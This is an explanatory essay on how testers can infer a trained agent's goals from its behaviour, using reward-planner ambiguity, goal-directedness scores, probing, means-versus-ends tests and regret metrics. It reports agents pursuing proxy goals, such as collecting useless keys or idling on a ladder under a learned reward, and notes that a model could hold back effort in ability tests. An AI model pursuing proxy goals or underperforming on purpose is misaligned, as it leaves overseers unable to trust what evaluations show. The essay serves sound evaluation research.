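| −1 for the action the agent takes in each state, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

A program for any of these contrived pairs needs only a description of the policy and a few extra lines. No other pair that fits the policy can have a much shorter program, because applying its planner to its reward function also produces the policy. Simplicity therefore gives no reason to reject the contrived pairs.

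Every sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour also has an opposite of almost the same length. If an agent seeks coins and plans well, its behaviour equally fits an agent that hates coins and always plans to get the result it likes least. The second explanation needs only two extra minus signs, one for the reward function and one for the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is much longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. They offered this as a conjecture, and it may not apply to a small maze agent that nearly always takes the shortest route. For such an agent, "seeks the coin and plans well" could be about as short as the contrived pairs, though the mirror image would still be a problem.

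The usual reply is to add assumptions about the planner. The noisy-rational model used in inverse planning, for example, rules out both the mirror image and the planner that ignores rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this model too strong for people, whose errors are often systematic. If a trained agent always misses narrow openings, a tester using this model may wrongly conclude that the agent dislikes whatever is behind them.

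Weaker assumptions are possible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that infers specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences. They also see promise in a method that starts from a noisy-rational planner and adjusts it to fit systematic errors. People often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions of this kind that do not come from observation.

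A tester can also test an agent's abilities separately, but the results are still observations of behaviour, so the theorem covers them too. They help only if the tester assumes that an agent that can find a line in one level can also find it in a similar level where a gem is present. A neural network's internal activity is a different kind of evidence, but the tester needs assumptions to interpret it as well.

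### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

A tester who knows an agent's goal and knows that it plans perfectly may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied an agent that acts as if it had a world model, meaning a set of assumptions about what causes what. They assumed that this model correctly predicts the results of every action in the training environment, and asked what that implies about the agent's behaviour in other environments.

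Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to make as many patients as possible healthy. Blood pressure, which takes one of two levels, also affects the outcome. In training, 40% of patients have level 1. The AI is then used on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues constructed two world models that agree on all the training data but lead to opposite treatments for the new patients.

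| Situation | Healthy with A | Healthy with B |
|---|---|---|
| Training, under either world model | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, under world model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, under world model 2 | 80% | 40% |

For example, consider 100 patients. Fixing the level at 1 with the drug doesn't affect the 40 who would have level 1 anyway, so the training data show how they respond: 20 become healthy with A and all 40 with B. The training data never show how the other 60 respond at level 1. If all 60 would become healthy with A and none with B, A would be ahead by 60 − 20 = 40 patients. If the reverse is true, B would be ahead by 60 + 20 = 80.

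In the paper's terms, B's advantage over A is at least −0.4, and A's advantage over B is at least −0.8. The tester can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's minimum advantage is above zero. Neither minimum is above zero, so the AI might choose either treatment. If it chose A, a tester with only the training data could wrongly conclude that it was no longer trying to make patients healthy.

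Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when the data do allow a prediction. In this example, where the treatment does not affect blood pressure and the AI has no other information about the patient, the tester can rule out A if

P(level 1 and healthy, with B) + P(level 1 and not healthy, with A) > 1

This condition holds exactly when B's lead among patients who already have level 1 is larger than the number of patients who don't. Suppose 80 of 100 patients have level 1, and 60 of them become healthy with B but only 30 with A. B leads by 30. Even if the other 20 patients all became healthy only with A, B would still lead by 10, so an AI with this goal will choose B. If level 1 occurs in half the training cases or fewer, we can't make a prediction, however well B does.

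This makes it difficult to design a conflict between goals, because such a test often needs conditions that were rare or absent in training, where the agent's world model is least constrained. An agent that pursues coins might run past one in the middle of a level if, in its world model, coins there were impossible to collect. Observing the agent in several training environments can narrow the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues proved that no amount of training data can rule out either treatment if the agent knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what.

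Relaxing the assumptions weakens their bounds. If the AI's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, the minimum advantages fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. They also considered an AI that pursues its own measure of health instead of the intended one. If its measure indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the intended one does, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. With no known relationship between the two measures, both bounds are −1 and provide no information.

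### Testing each ability separately

In a maze, the simplest control is to remove the conflict. If an agent goes to the gem when both objects are present, the tester can remove the gem, leave the line in the same square, and run the agent again. If the agent reaches the line in 95% of these levels, it can evidently see the line and find a route, so a missing ability is an unlikely reason for choosing the gem. If it reaches the line in only 30%, its choice of the gem is weak evidence about its goal. Geirhos and colleagues made the same check when they kept only pictures that every network could label. Unlike average episode length, this control tests whether the agent can reach that particular object by that particular route.

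Harder tasks need several abilities at once, and an agent may have each of them and still do badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared language models with the best performance their own abilities would allow. They define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities towards a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (best return its abilities allow − random return)

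A score of 1 means the model does as well as it can, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the testers have underestimated its abilities.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they added errors from the separate test to the true heights, chose the two blocks that appeared tallest, and recorded the tower's true height.

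With four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the tallest pair is 17 cm. Suppose the simulation predicts that a model with this measuring ability should average 16.8 cm, but the model's actual towers average 16.35 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.35 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 75%. Comparing it with a perfect builder would lower the score to 67.5% by counting measuring errors the model could not avoid as a lack of goal-directedness.

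They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. Each model did each task 30 times with three blocks, 30 times with four and 30 times with five. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower.

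An online commentary, *GDM paper*, puts the scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, and above 70% for GPT-4. It objects that the measure is close to its maximum, so it cannot show whether later models are more goal-directed. This objection matters less to a tester who wants to explain a failure, since a score near 100% indicates that the agent's abilities account for most of the failure.

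Another task shows why the adjustment is useful. The models had to plan two towers of similar height and then build them, while 20% of their actions were replaced at random. No model did this perfectly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high goal-directedness, because they built about as well as they did when building was their only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was their only task but did no better than the others on the full task, so their goal-directedness was lower.

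A model may score low for reasons other than a different goal, such as losing track of information in a long conversation. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so conversation length was not the main cause, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. Telling a model to "really go for it" also improved its results, but they remained below what its abilities allowed.

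If a model also makes little effort in the ability tests, the testers underestimate what it can do and overestimate its goal-directedness. The method also assumes that the model knows how to combine the subtasks, and that the testers can predict its performance on the whole task from its performance on the parts. This works for block towers but may not work for open-ended tasks.

Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt. They suggest that training models to give short answers or finish quickly could conflict with careful measurement. A score of 75% is therefore consistent with a competing goal, but does not show what that goal would be.

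### Comparing actions with a decoded map

A separate test can show that an agent can read a map, but not whether it read a particular map correctly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to check this by looking inside the model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B grids as text, ranging from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15, and asked it to reach a goal square in the fewest steps. They also ran tests with keys and doors.

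The agent's behaviour already suggested that difficulty caused many of the errors. Every move was optimal on grids without internal walls, but only 66.6% were optimal in the densest mazes. The instruction was the same throughout, so a different goal would not by itself explain this decline. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves its difficulty unchanged, had no significant effect.

Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads another network's internal activations, to find out what the model had encoded about each grid. The probe took the coordinates of a square and the activations from just before the model began to reason, and predicted whether the square contained a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. They repeated this for every square to produce a decoded map, then worked out the best moves on this map and compared them with the model's actual moves.

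On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. The share ranged from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% on grids with few walls. Arghal and colleagues concluded that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal.

Probe errors make this conclusion less certain. A nonlinear probe identified 75.7% of squares correctly on 11-by-11 grids, but a linear probe identified only 39.1%. The information was therefore not easy to decode, and some errors in the decoded map may come from the probe rather than the model.

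Overall, 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the true grid, and 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map. On the largest grids, the published rates imply that about 13 moves in 100 were optimal only on the decoded map and about 13 only on the true grid. If the decoded map accurately recorded what the model acted on, it should predict the moves better than the true grid does.

Some wrong moves will be right on any inaccurate map by chance. A tester could estimate how many by scoring the same moves on a map decoded from a different run on a grid of the same size. Only a share well above this baseline would be evidence that the agent had misread the grid.

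Arghal and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations changed the model's moves. They copied in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, so that a different move was best. Copying a single layer did not change the chosen move in any of 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it, but doing so replaces so much of the network's activity that it does not show which information mattered. It is therefore uncertain whether the model chose its moves using the information the probe decoded.

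## Separating means from ends

Suppose a tester has checked that an agent can see a key and reach it, and the agent reliably picks the key up. The agent may want keys for their own sake, in which case collecting keys is a terminal goal. Or it may want something behind a locked door, in which case getting the key is only an instrumental goal. Keys are useful for many terminal goals, so fetching one is weak evidence about which terminal goal the agent has.

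Bayes' rule shows how weak. In the table below, the tester starts with three candidate goals and sees the agent take a key.

| Candidate goal | Probability before | Chance of taking a needed key | Probability after | Chance of taking a useless key | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open chests | 50% | 0.9 | 50% | 0.1 | 19% |
| Get through the door | 30% | 0.9 | 30% | 0.1 | 12% |
| Collect keys | 20% | 0.9 | 20% | 0.9 | 69% |

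When the chests and the door are locked, the agent has a 0.9 probability of taking the key under each of the three goals, so seeing it take the key doesn't change the probabilities of the goals. Even a hundred such observations wouldn't change them, although they would count against a goal for which keys are useless. If the chests and the door are already open, only an agent whose goal is to collect keys has much reason to take the key, and seeing it do so once raises the probability of that goal from 20% to 69%.

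Testing a classifier doesn't require separating means from ends, because a network doesn't answer "cat" as a step towards anything else. One feature may stand in for another, but the tester can separate them by editing the picture. To find out whether an agent pursues something as a means or as an end, the tester has to change what the agent's actions lead to.

### Keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues separated means from ends in an environment called Keys and Chests. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. Only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless.

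In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues described its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They thought this goal, like other proxy goals, may have been easier to learn because the agent achieved it more often.

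The detours alone are weaker evidence for that goal than they appear. The researchers trained the agent with γ = 0.999, so a detour of 20 steps reduces the discounted reward for the last chest by only 2%. An agent pursuing only chests would therefore lose little by making one. Chasing the inventory pictures sacrificed much more reward, because it could mean losing a chest altogether.

The agent also never saw a surplus of keys in training. In a maze with three keys and six chests, for example, each opening uses up one key and one chest, so there are always three more chests than keys. An agent that sought chests could have learned that another key is always worth having. Its behaviour in the test could then reflect a false belief about keys, of the kind that Bellot and colleagues showed training data cannot rule out.

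Arghal and colleagues, who decoded maps from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, also gave the model text grids in which a key was sometimes useful. They generated about 100 runs for each type of grid and kept the instruction to take the shortest route to the goal.

| Grid | Use of the key | Runs in which the model took it |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | Needed to open the door | 100% |
| The door is gone | None | 17% |
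| Two equally short routes, with a key on one | None | 67.3% |

The fall from 100% to 17% suggests that the model took the key mainly as a means. Useless keys still seemed to attract it, since 75% of its wrong moves in the grid with no door went towards the key. However, fewer than 3% of its moves were wrong, and many of those could have gone that way by chance. If a square offers two wrong moves and one leads towards the key, an agent with no interest in keys will still choose that one in about half of its wrong moves from that square.

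On the grids with two equal routes, taking the key doesn't lengthen the path, so even a slight attraction to it could decide the route. The 67.3% is well above an even split, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. But an even split is the right baseline only if the model would take each route equally often without the key. Arghal and colleagues ran the same grids without the key, so a tester could check this by counting how often the model took the route where the key had been. The published results don't include this count, but they give the overlap between the paths with and without the key, which averaged 65.6%. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

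Arghal and colleagues conjectured that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association. Their prompt could also be the cause, because it included the rules for keys and doors and an example grid containing both, even for grids without a door. A tester could remove those rules or replace the key with an unfamiliar symbol to see which explanation holds.

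### How training can turn a means into an end

An agent may come to pursue a means for its own sake because the reward function it trained on treats the means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses this in terms of reward and value. The reward of a state is what it is worth in itself, while its value also includes the rewards an agent can expect afterwards. Holding a key, for example, may have no reward but a high value.

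A learned reward function r̂ conflates the two if, after rescaling and shifting, it is a mixture of the true reward r and the value V:

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

Here c is a positive number, k is any number, and β is the degree of conflation, from 0 to 1. At β = 1, the learned reward expresses only value.

Marklund and colleagues illustrated the danger with three states. In each, the agent can choose to stay or to move.

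| State | Reward per step | If the agent stays | If the agent moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | It remains there | It reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, and otherwise remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | It remains there | It reaches the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M | It returns to the common state | It returns to the common state |

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. The best policy is always to move. The agent then spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, which earns 19 points every 17 steps, or 1.12 per step. Starting at the instrumental goal saves an average of 15 steps of waiting, each worth 1.12 points. The instrumental goal's value is therefore 16.8 points higher than the common state's, even though its reward is −1.

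Suppose the learned reward is 87% reward and 13% value, with the common state set to 0. The instrumental goal gets 0.87 × (−1) + 0.13 × 16.8, or about 1.31. The terminal goal gets about 19.9. The agent's learned reward averages 1.24 per step if it keeps moving, but is 1.31 per step if it stays at the instrumental goal. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay there forever and get a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible under any policy. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

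A conflated reward gives the agent its bonus again at every step the agent stays in the state that earns it, whereas the shaping bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell described are cancelled by later subtractions.

Conflation can arise when developers learn a reward function from people's choices. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm looks for rewards that give the preferred clips higher totals. Suppose both clips start in state s and last one step, with one ending in state a and the other in state b. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, the probability that they prefer the clip ending in a is

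σ([r(s) + V(a)] − [r(s) + V(b)]) = σ(V(a) − V(b))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability. The algorithm assumes that the clips show everything people care about, so it models the same probability as σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)). With unlimited data, it matches the choices only if r̂(a) − r̂(b) = V(a) − V(b). If the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value everywhere, up to a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, an agent trained on this reward will stay at the instrumental goal whenever M is above about 1.08.

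The exact result requires people to judge the value of each state correctly and to compare single steps. With longer clips, the method learns some mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real cases, but they point to similar behaviour in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward function in 2018. To finish the level, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stopped at the ladder's top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level ends the game, whereas the agent can stand on the rung indefinitely. A tester's list of candidate goals should therefore include steps people would recognise as progress, especially ones an agent can repeat or prolong.

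### Changing what the means is good for

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that suggests how to separate a means from an end. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so if they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car, he does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have a reason to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

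Under this definition, an agent intends both its ends and the means to them. Supplying a robot with beans will stop it from fetching them, whether it fetches them to make coffee or because having beans is its terminal goal. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to supply the coffee. If the robot still fetches beans, coffee was not its only reason for fetching them.

An agent in a maze picks up a key, unlocks a chest and takes the coin inside. A tester can test whether the agent wants the coin or the key.

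1. Make the means useless. Leave the chest visibly open and the key in its usual place. If the agent wants only the coin, it should go straight to the chest.
2. Supply the end directly. Give the agent the coin at the start and leave the chest empty. If it still goes out of its way for the key, it has some other reason for wanting it.
3. Offer the end by another route. Lock the chest again, but put a second coin in the open, closer than the key, and end the run when the agent takes either coin. An agent that wants only a coin should take the open one.
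4. Retest after a delay. Repeat the changed level once the agent has had time to discover that the key is no longer needed.

Supplying the end is hard to interpret by itself, because an agent that has everything it wants may wander over to the key when it has nothing else to pursue. A small penalty for each step gives the agent a reason to stand still, if it cares about the penalty. Offering another route avoids this problem, because the agent still has something to pursue. The tester can then move the open coin further away to measure how many extra steps the agent will take to avoid needing the key. In every case, the tester should check that the agent can collect an open coin when there is no key.

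An agent may also have more than one reason for acting. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a woman donates to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and no single benefit would be enough to make her donate. Similarly, an agent that wants both the key and the coin may stop when it is given the coin, even though the key mattered too. Ward and colleagues' behavioural version of the definition also assumes that the agent adapts optimally to each change, but trained networks often don't.

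Infants seem to understand the difference between means and ends by about their first birthday. In one study, 12-month-olds recognised that a person was pulling a cloth to get the toy on top of it. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests for this ability in machine-learning models that watch an agent. The models first see the agent fetch a key, use it to remove a green barrier and go to an object. A model passes if it then predicts that the agent will fetch the key only when the barrier blocks the object.

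The benchmark includes scenes in which the barrier is present but not in the way, a control that is also useful for testing agents. If the tester removes the door, both an agent that understands what the key is for and an agent with the reflex "when you see a door, fetch the key" will leave the key alone. If the door is visible but irrelevant, only the agent with the reflex should fetch the key. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) applies a similar contrast in usefulness to language models with software tools.

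The three baseline models in Gandhi and colleagues' tests scored about 99% when there was no barrier, but between 47% and 63% in the comparison with a blocking barrier, where guessing scores 50%. The models tended to predict that the agent would go straight to the object. A tester who uses a model to interpret an agent's runs should therefore check that the model recognises when a detour is necessary.

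### When the agent keeps pursuing a useless means

Psychologists have long used a related test on animals, outcome devaluation, which makes the end worthless instead of the means. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then taught one group to dislike the food it had worked for and a control group to dislike the free food. In a test where pressing the lever produced no food, the first group pressed less than the control group.

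Because the lever delivered no food during the test, the rats could not learn then that pressing led to a food they now disliked. The first group had to combine what it knew about the lever with its new dislike of the food, so its pressing had been at least partly a means to that food. The control group had also learned to dislike a food, and later tests confirmed that its dislike was about as strong, so a general effect of the treatment does not explain the difference between the groups.

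Animal researchers sometimes score such tests with a ratio, as in *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons*. They subtract presses for the devalued food from presses for the valued food, then divide by total presses. Like shape bias, this ratio doesn't show how many responses the subject made, so a tester should also report the counts.

An action that persists after its outcome is devalued may be a habit, triggered by a cue whatever the outcome is now worth, rather than an end in itself. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed the levers as much as other rats did when no pellets came. Once the levers delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others. If pressing had been their goal, the return of the pellets should have mattered less.

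The animal may also have failed to register the change. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, taught thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. They made some rats ill immediately after a session with the solution and the others six hours later, too late to create an aversion. The next day, with no solution available, the rats with the aversion performed the second action less often than the others but the first just as often. In another experiment, rats with the aversion also performed the first action less often if they had tasted the solution again before the test. Apparently, they had to taste it again before the aversion affected the first action.

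Fetching a key is also an early step in a sequence, so the agent may keep doing it because it has not yet connected that step with the change at the end. A network may not share the rats' limitation, though. The following tests can help distinguish the explanations.

| Test | Keys are a terminal goal | Fetching the key is a habit | The agent has not noticed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for signs of the change in its other behaviour | Present | Present | Absent |
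| Make the change more obvious | Still fetches the key | Still fetches the key | Stops |
| Move the key | Goes to the new place | May repeat the old movements | Goes to the new place |
| Let it learn from the results | Still fetches the key | Gradually stops | Stops once it sees that the key is useless |

In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1, but enhanced by D2, receptor antagonists*, rats kept pressing a lever for devalued food but visited the place where the food arrived less often. They had evidently registered the devaluation, so habit explained the pressing better than a failure to notice did. Similarly, if an agent still fetches the key but then walks through an open door without trying to unlock it, it has probably noticed that the door is open.

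Moving the key rules out a habit tied to one route, but not a general reflex such as "approach any key in view". The Keys and Chests agent found keys in new mazes, so it had not just memorised movements. But it also tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which fits a reflex towards anything that looks like a key at least as well as a goal of collecting keys. In training it had never had more keys than it could use, so it may not have known that some were useless. The experiment shows that the agent pursued keys it could not use, but not whether it did so from a reflex, from a goal of collecting keys, or because it did not know they were useless.

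Retesting after a delay helps only if the agent can learn in the meantime. The Keys and Chests network had no memory, so with its weights fixed it would give each action the same probability whenever it saw the same screen. Further training might stop it collecting useless keys, but it might do so by changing the network's goal. A language-model agent can learn within a run, because the results of its earlier actions stay in its context.

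In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) proposed a devaluation experiment for such agents, though they have not run it. A tester would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer, make the outcome worthless, and test both without feedback. The tester could devalue the outcome by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. If only the copy trained for longer keeps taking the action that earned the outcome, and it still knows which action earns which outcome, this suggests a habit. If both copies keep taking that action and know little about which action earns which outcome, they may not know which actions the change affects.

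The length of training may be an unreliable guide, since five attempts to create habits in healthy people through overtraining failed. A language model might also imitate the pattern because it has read about habits. Schulz and Scheuber therefore put most weight on a test inside the network, in which the tester silences the direct pathway from the cue to the action. If the agent then stops working for the worthless outcome, the cause was a habit. For this test, the tester has to find a pathway for habits that is separate from the one for goals, and some networks may not have one.

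## Reporting the average or the worst case across environment variants

Testing one agent with the walls, objects and keys in different places produces many results. The simplest summary is the average across variants. But an agent that fails completely in one variant out of fifty and is perfect in the rest averages 98%, and the variant it fails may be the only one in which its goal conflicts with the intended goal.

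### What an average hides

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied the same problem in classifiers. They placed photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. They divided the images into four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background, and reported

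worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy in any group

Suppose a test set has 475 waterbirds on water, 475 landbirds on land, 25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water. A classifier that uses only the background labels 950 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, so its average accuracy is 95%. It gets every mismatched picture wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The average hides the shortcut because it weights each group by size, and the groups where a shortcut fails are usually small, since a classifier is less likely to learn a shortcut that often fails in training. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

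Worst-group accuracy is also useful when nobody knows how often each group will occur in practice. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest one.

These reasons for not relying on an average also apply to agents, but the groups are harder to define. Sagawa and colleagues could sort every picture into one of four groups because they already suspected that classifiers were relying on the background. Even a small maze has far more layouts than anyone can test, and no labels identify which shortcut each layout would expose. A tester has to choose a factor to vary, such as the position of the cheese, and may miss a failure that depends on something else.

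Scale is also a problem because the best possible return differs from level to level, whereas a classifier can in principle score 100% in every group.

### From return to regret

Suppose a tester runs an agent in three variants.

| Variant | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's return is lowest in variant C, where walls seal off the goal and no agent could earn anything. Its regret, the best possible return minus the agent's return, is highest in variant B, where the agent actually fails.

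Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) argued in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that a program designing training levels to minimise the agent's return can succeed by building mazes with unreachable goals, but gains nothing from such mazes if it maximises regret instead. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues observed the problem in practice in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. When their program collected levels with low returns, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of them for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels.

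Regret still depends on the units of reward. If the best possible return is 100 and the agent earns 95, its regret is 5. That is more than its regret in variant B, although it did much better here. Dividing regret by the best return corrects this, but it exaggerates failures in variants where little was at stake and is undefined in variant C. A tester should therefore report the best return next to the regret.

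Regret also doesn't distinguish a missed opportunity from damage. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes comparing the agent's return with the baseline value, which is the return if nobody deploys the agent. Suppose the best possible return is 10 in two variants and the agent earns 7 in both, so its regret is 3 in each. If the baseline is 5 in the first variant and 9 in the second, the agent helped in the first and did harm in the second.

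To measure the degree of harm, they add an orthogonal value, the expected return of a very simple trajectory unrelated to what people want. Their example is the building game Minecraft, where random blocks would replace a city that a player had spent a long time building. They call performance V η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

If the orthogonal value is 0, earning 7 when the baseline is 9 meets this condition for η up to 2/9, or about 22%. The definition averages over everything the designer is uncertain about, but a tester can record the baseline for each variant separately. In the maze games, the baseline is 0 because nothing happens unless the mouse moves. The baseline matters more for an agent that can delete files people already depend on.

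### Estimating the best possible return

In a small maze with one piece of cheese, the shortest path gives the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the best possible return exactly for their version of Keys and Chests, where a level has either three keys and ten chests or the reverse. With three keys, there are 6 orders for collecting the keys, 720 ways to choose three chests in order, and 5 ways to interleave the two so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest. Their program checked all 21,600 resulting sequences.

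In larger environments, a tester has to estimate the best possible return. A common method uses the highest return the agent has earned so far in that variant, but this can underestimate regret where the agent does worst. If the agent earns 1 in every run of variant B, its highest return is also 1, and its estimated regret is 0 instead of 3. The method likewise gives the same score to a solvable maze that the agent never solves and to an unsolvable maze.

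Chance can cause the opposite error. Suppose a level offers only a gamble with a 10% chance of winning 10 points. No policy has an expected score above 1 point, but 20 runs have an 88% chance of including at least one win. When they do, an agent that played perfectly appears to have a regret of about 9.

Dennis and colleagues used a second agent to estimate how well an agent could do. This helps only if the second agent succeeds where the first one fails, and an agent with the same training may have learned the same wrong goal. A tester can reduce this risk by training the second agent on the variant being tested and rewarding it for the intended goal.

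*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the network's own value estimates. It looks for points in a run where the estimate is high and later falls, which suggests that a better policy could have earned more. This method does not require a successful run, but it can give an unsolvable level a high score if the value estimates are too high. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. In an evaluation, that rule would discard every variant in which the agent always fails, including those where it always pursues the wrong goal.

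In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked two common estimates of regret in a simulated robot-navigation task and found that they tracked the agent's success rate rather than its regret. A method meant to find failures could therefore select levels the agent had already mastered. The researchers suspected that the network's value estimates were poor because the robot could see so little of its surroundings.

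### Training against the worst case

Developers can use worst-case regret to train an agent as well as to evaluate a finished one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems about when training allows goal misgeneralization.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels in later use are distinguishing, meaning that pursuing a proxy goal there can reduce the return on the intended goal by more than C. The other levels are non-distinguishing. V_train and V_use are a policy's average returns on the intended goal in training and in later use, and training may stop within ε of the optimum.

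The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal optimally in later use and satisfies

V_train(π) ≥ max V_train − ε

V_use(π) < max V_use − βC

A policy that pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in the distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is 1%, ε is 2%, β is 100% and C is 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 in use. The theorem proves that ordinary training could accept such a policy, but not that it will find one.

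The second theorem concerns training that minimises the highest regret in any mix of levels. If π comes within ε of the lowest achievable value, then for every mix of levels in later use

V_use(π) ≥ max V_use − ε

A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in each one, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is 0. The regret of π is therefore at most ε in every level, and so is its average regret over any mix of levels. This guarantee does not depend on α, but it requires that training can select the distinguishing levels and rewards the intended goal correctly in them.

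The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose the cheese is on the left in one level and on the right in another, and the two look identical until the mouse has committed to a turn. No policy can avoid regret in both. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can stagnate on such levels even when the agent could still improve elsewhere, and proposed a method that continues learning. A fair evaluation compares the agent with the best policy that sees only what the agent sees.

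Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three maze games.

| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish in separate places | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

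With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, ordinary training produced agents that did well in ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal in distinguishing levels. Redundant information about the proxy made this more likely. In Cheese on a Dish, the network received the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When it received each position once, ordinary training was more robust even with few distinguishing levels.

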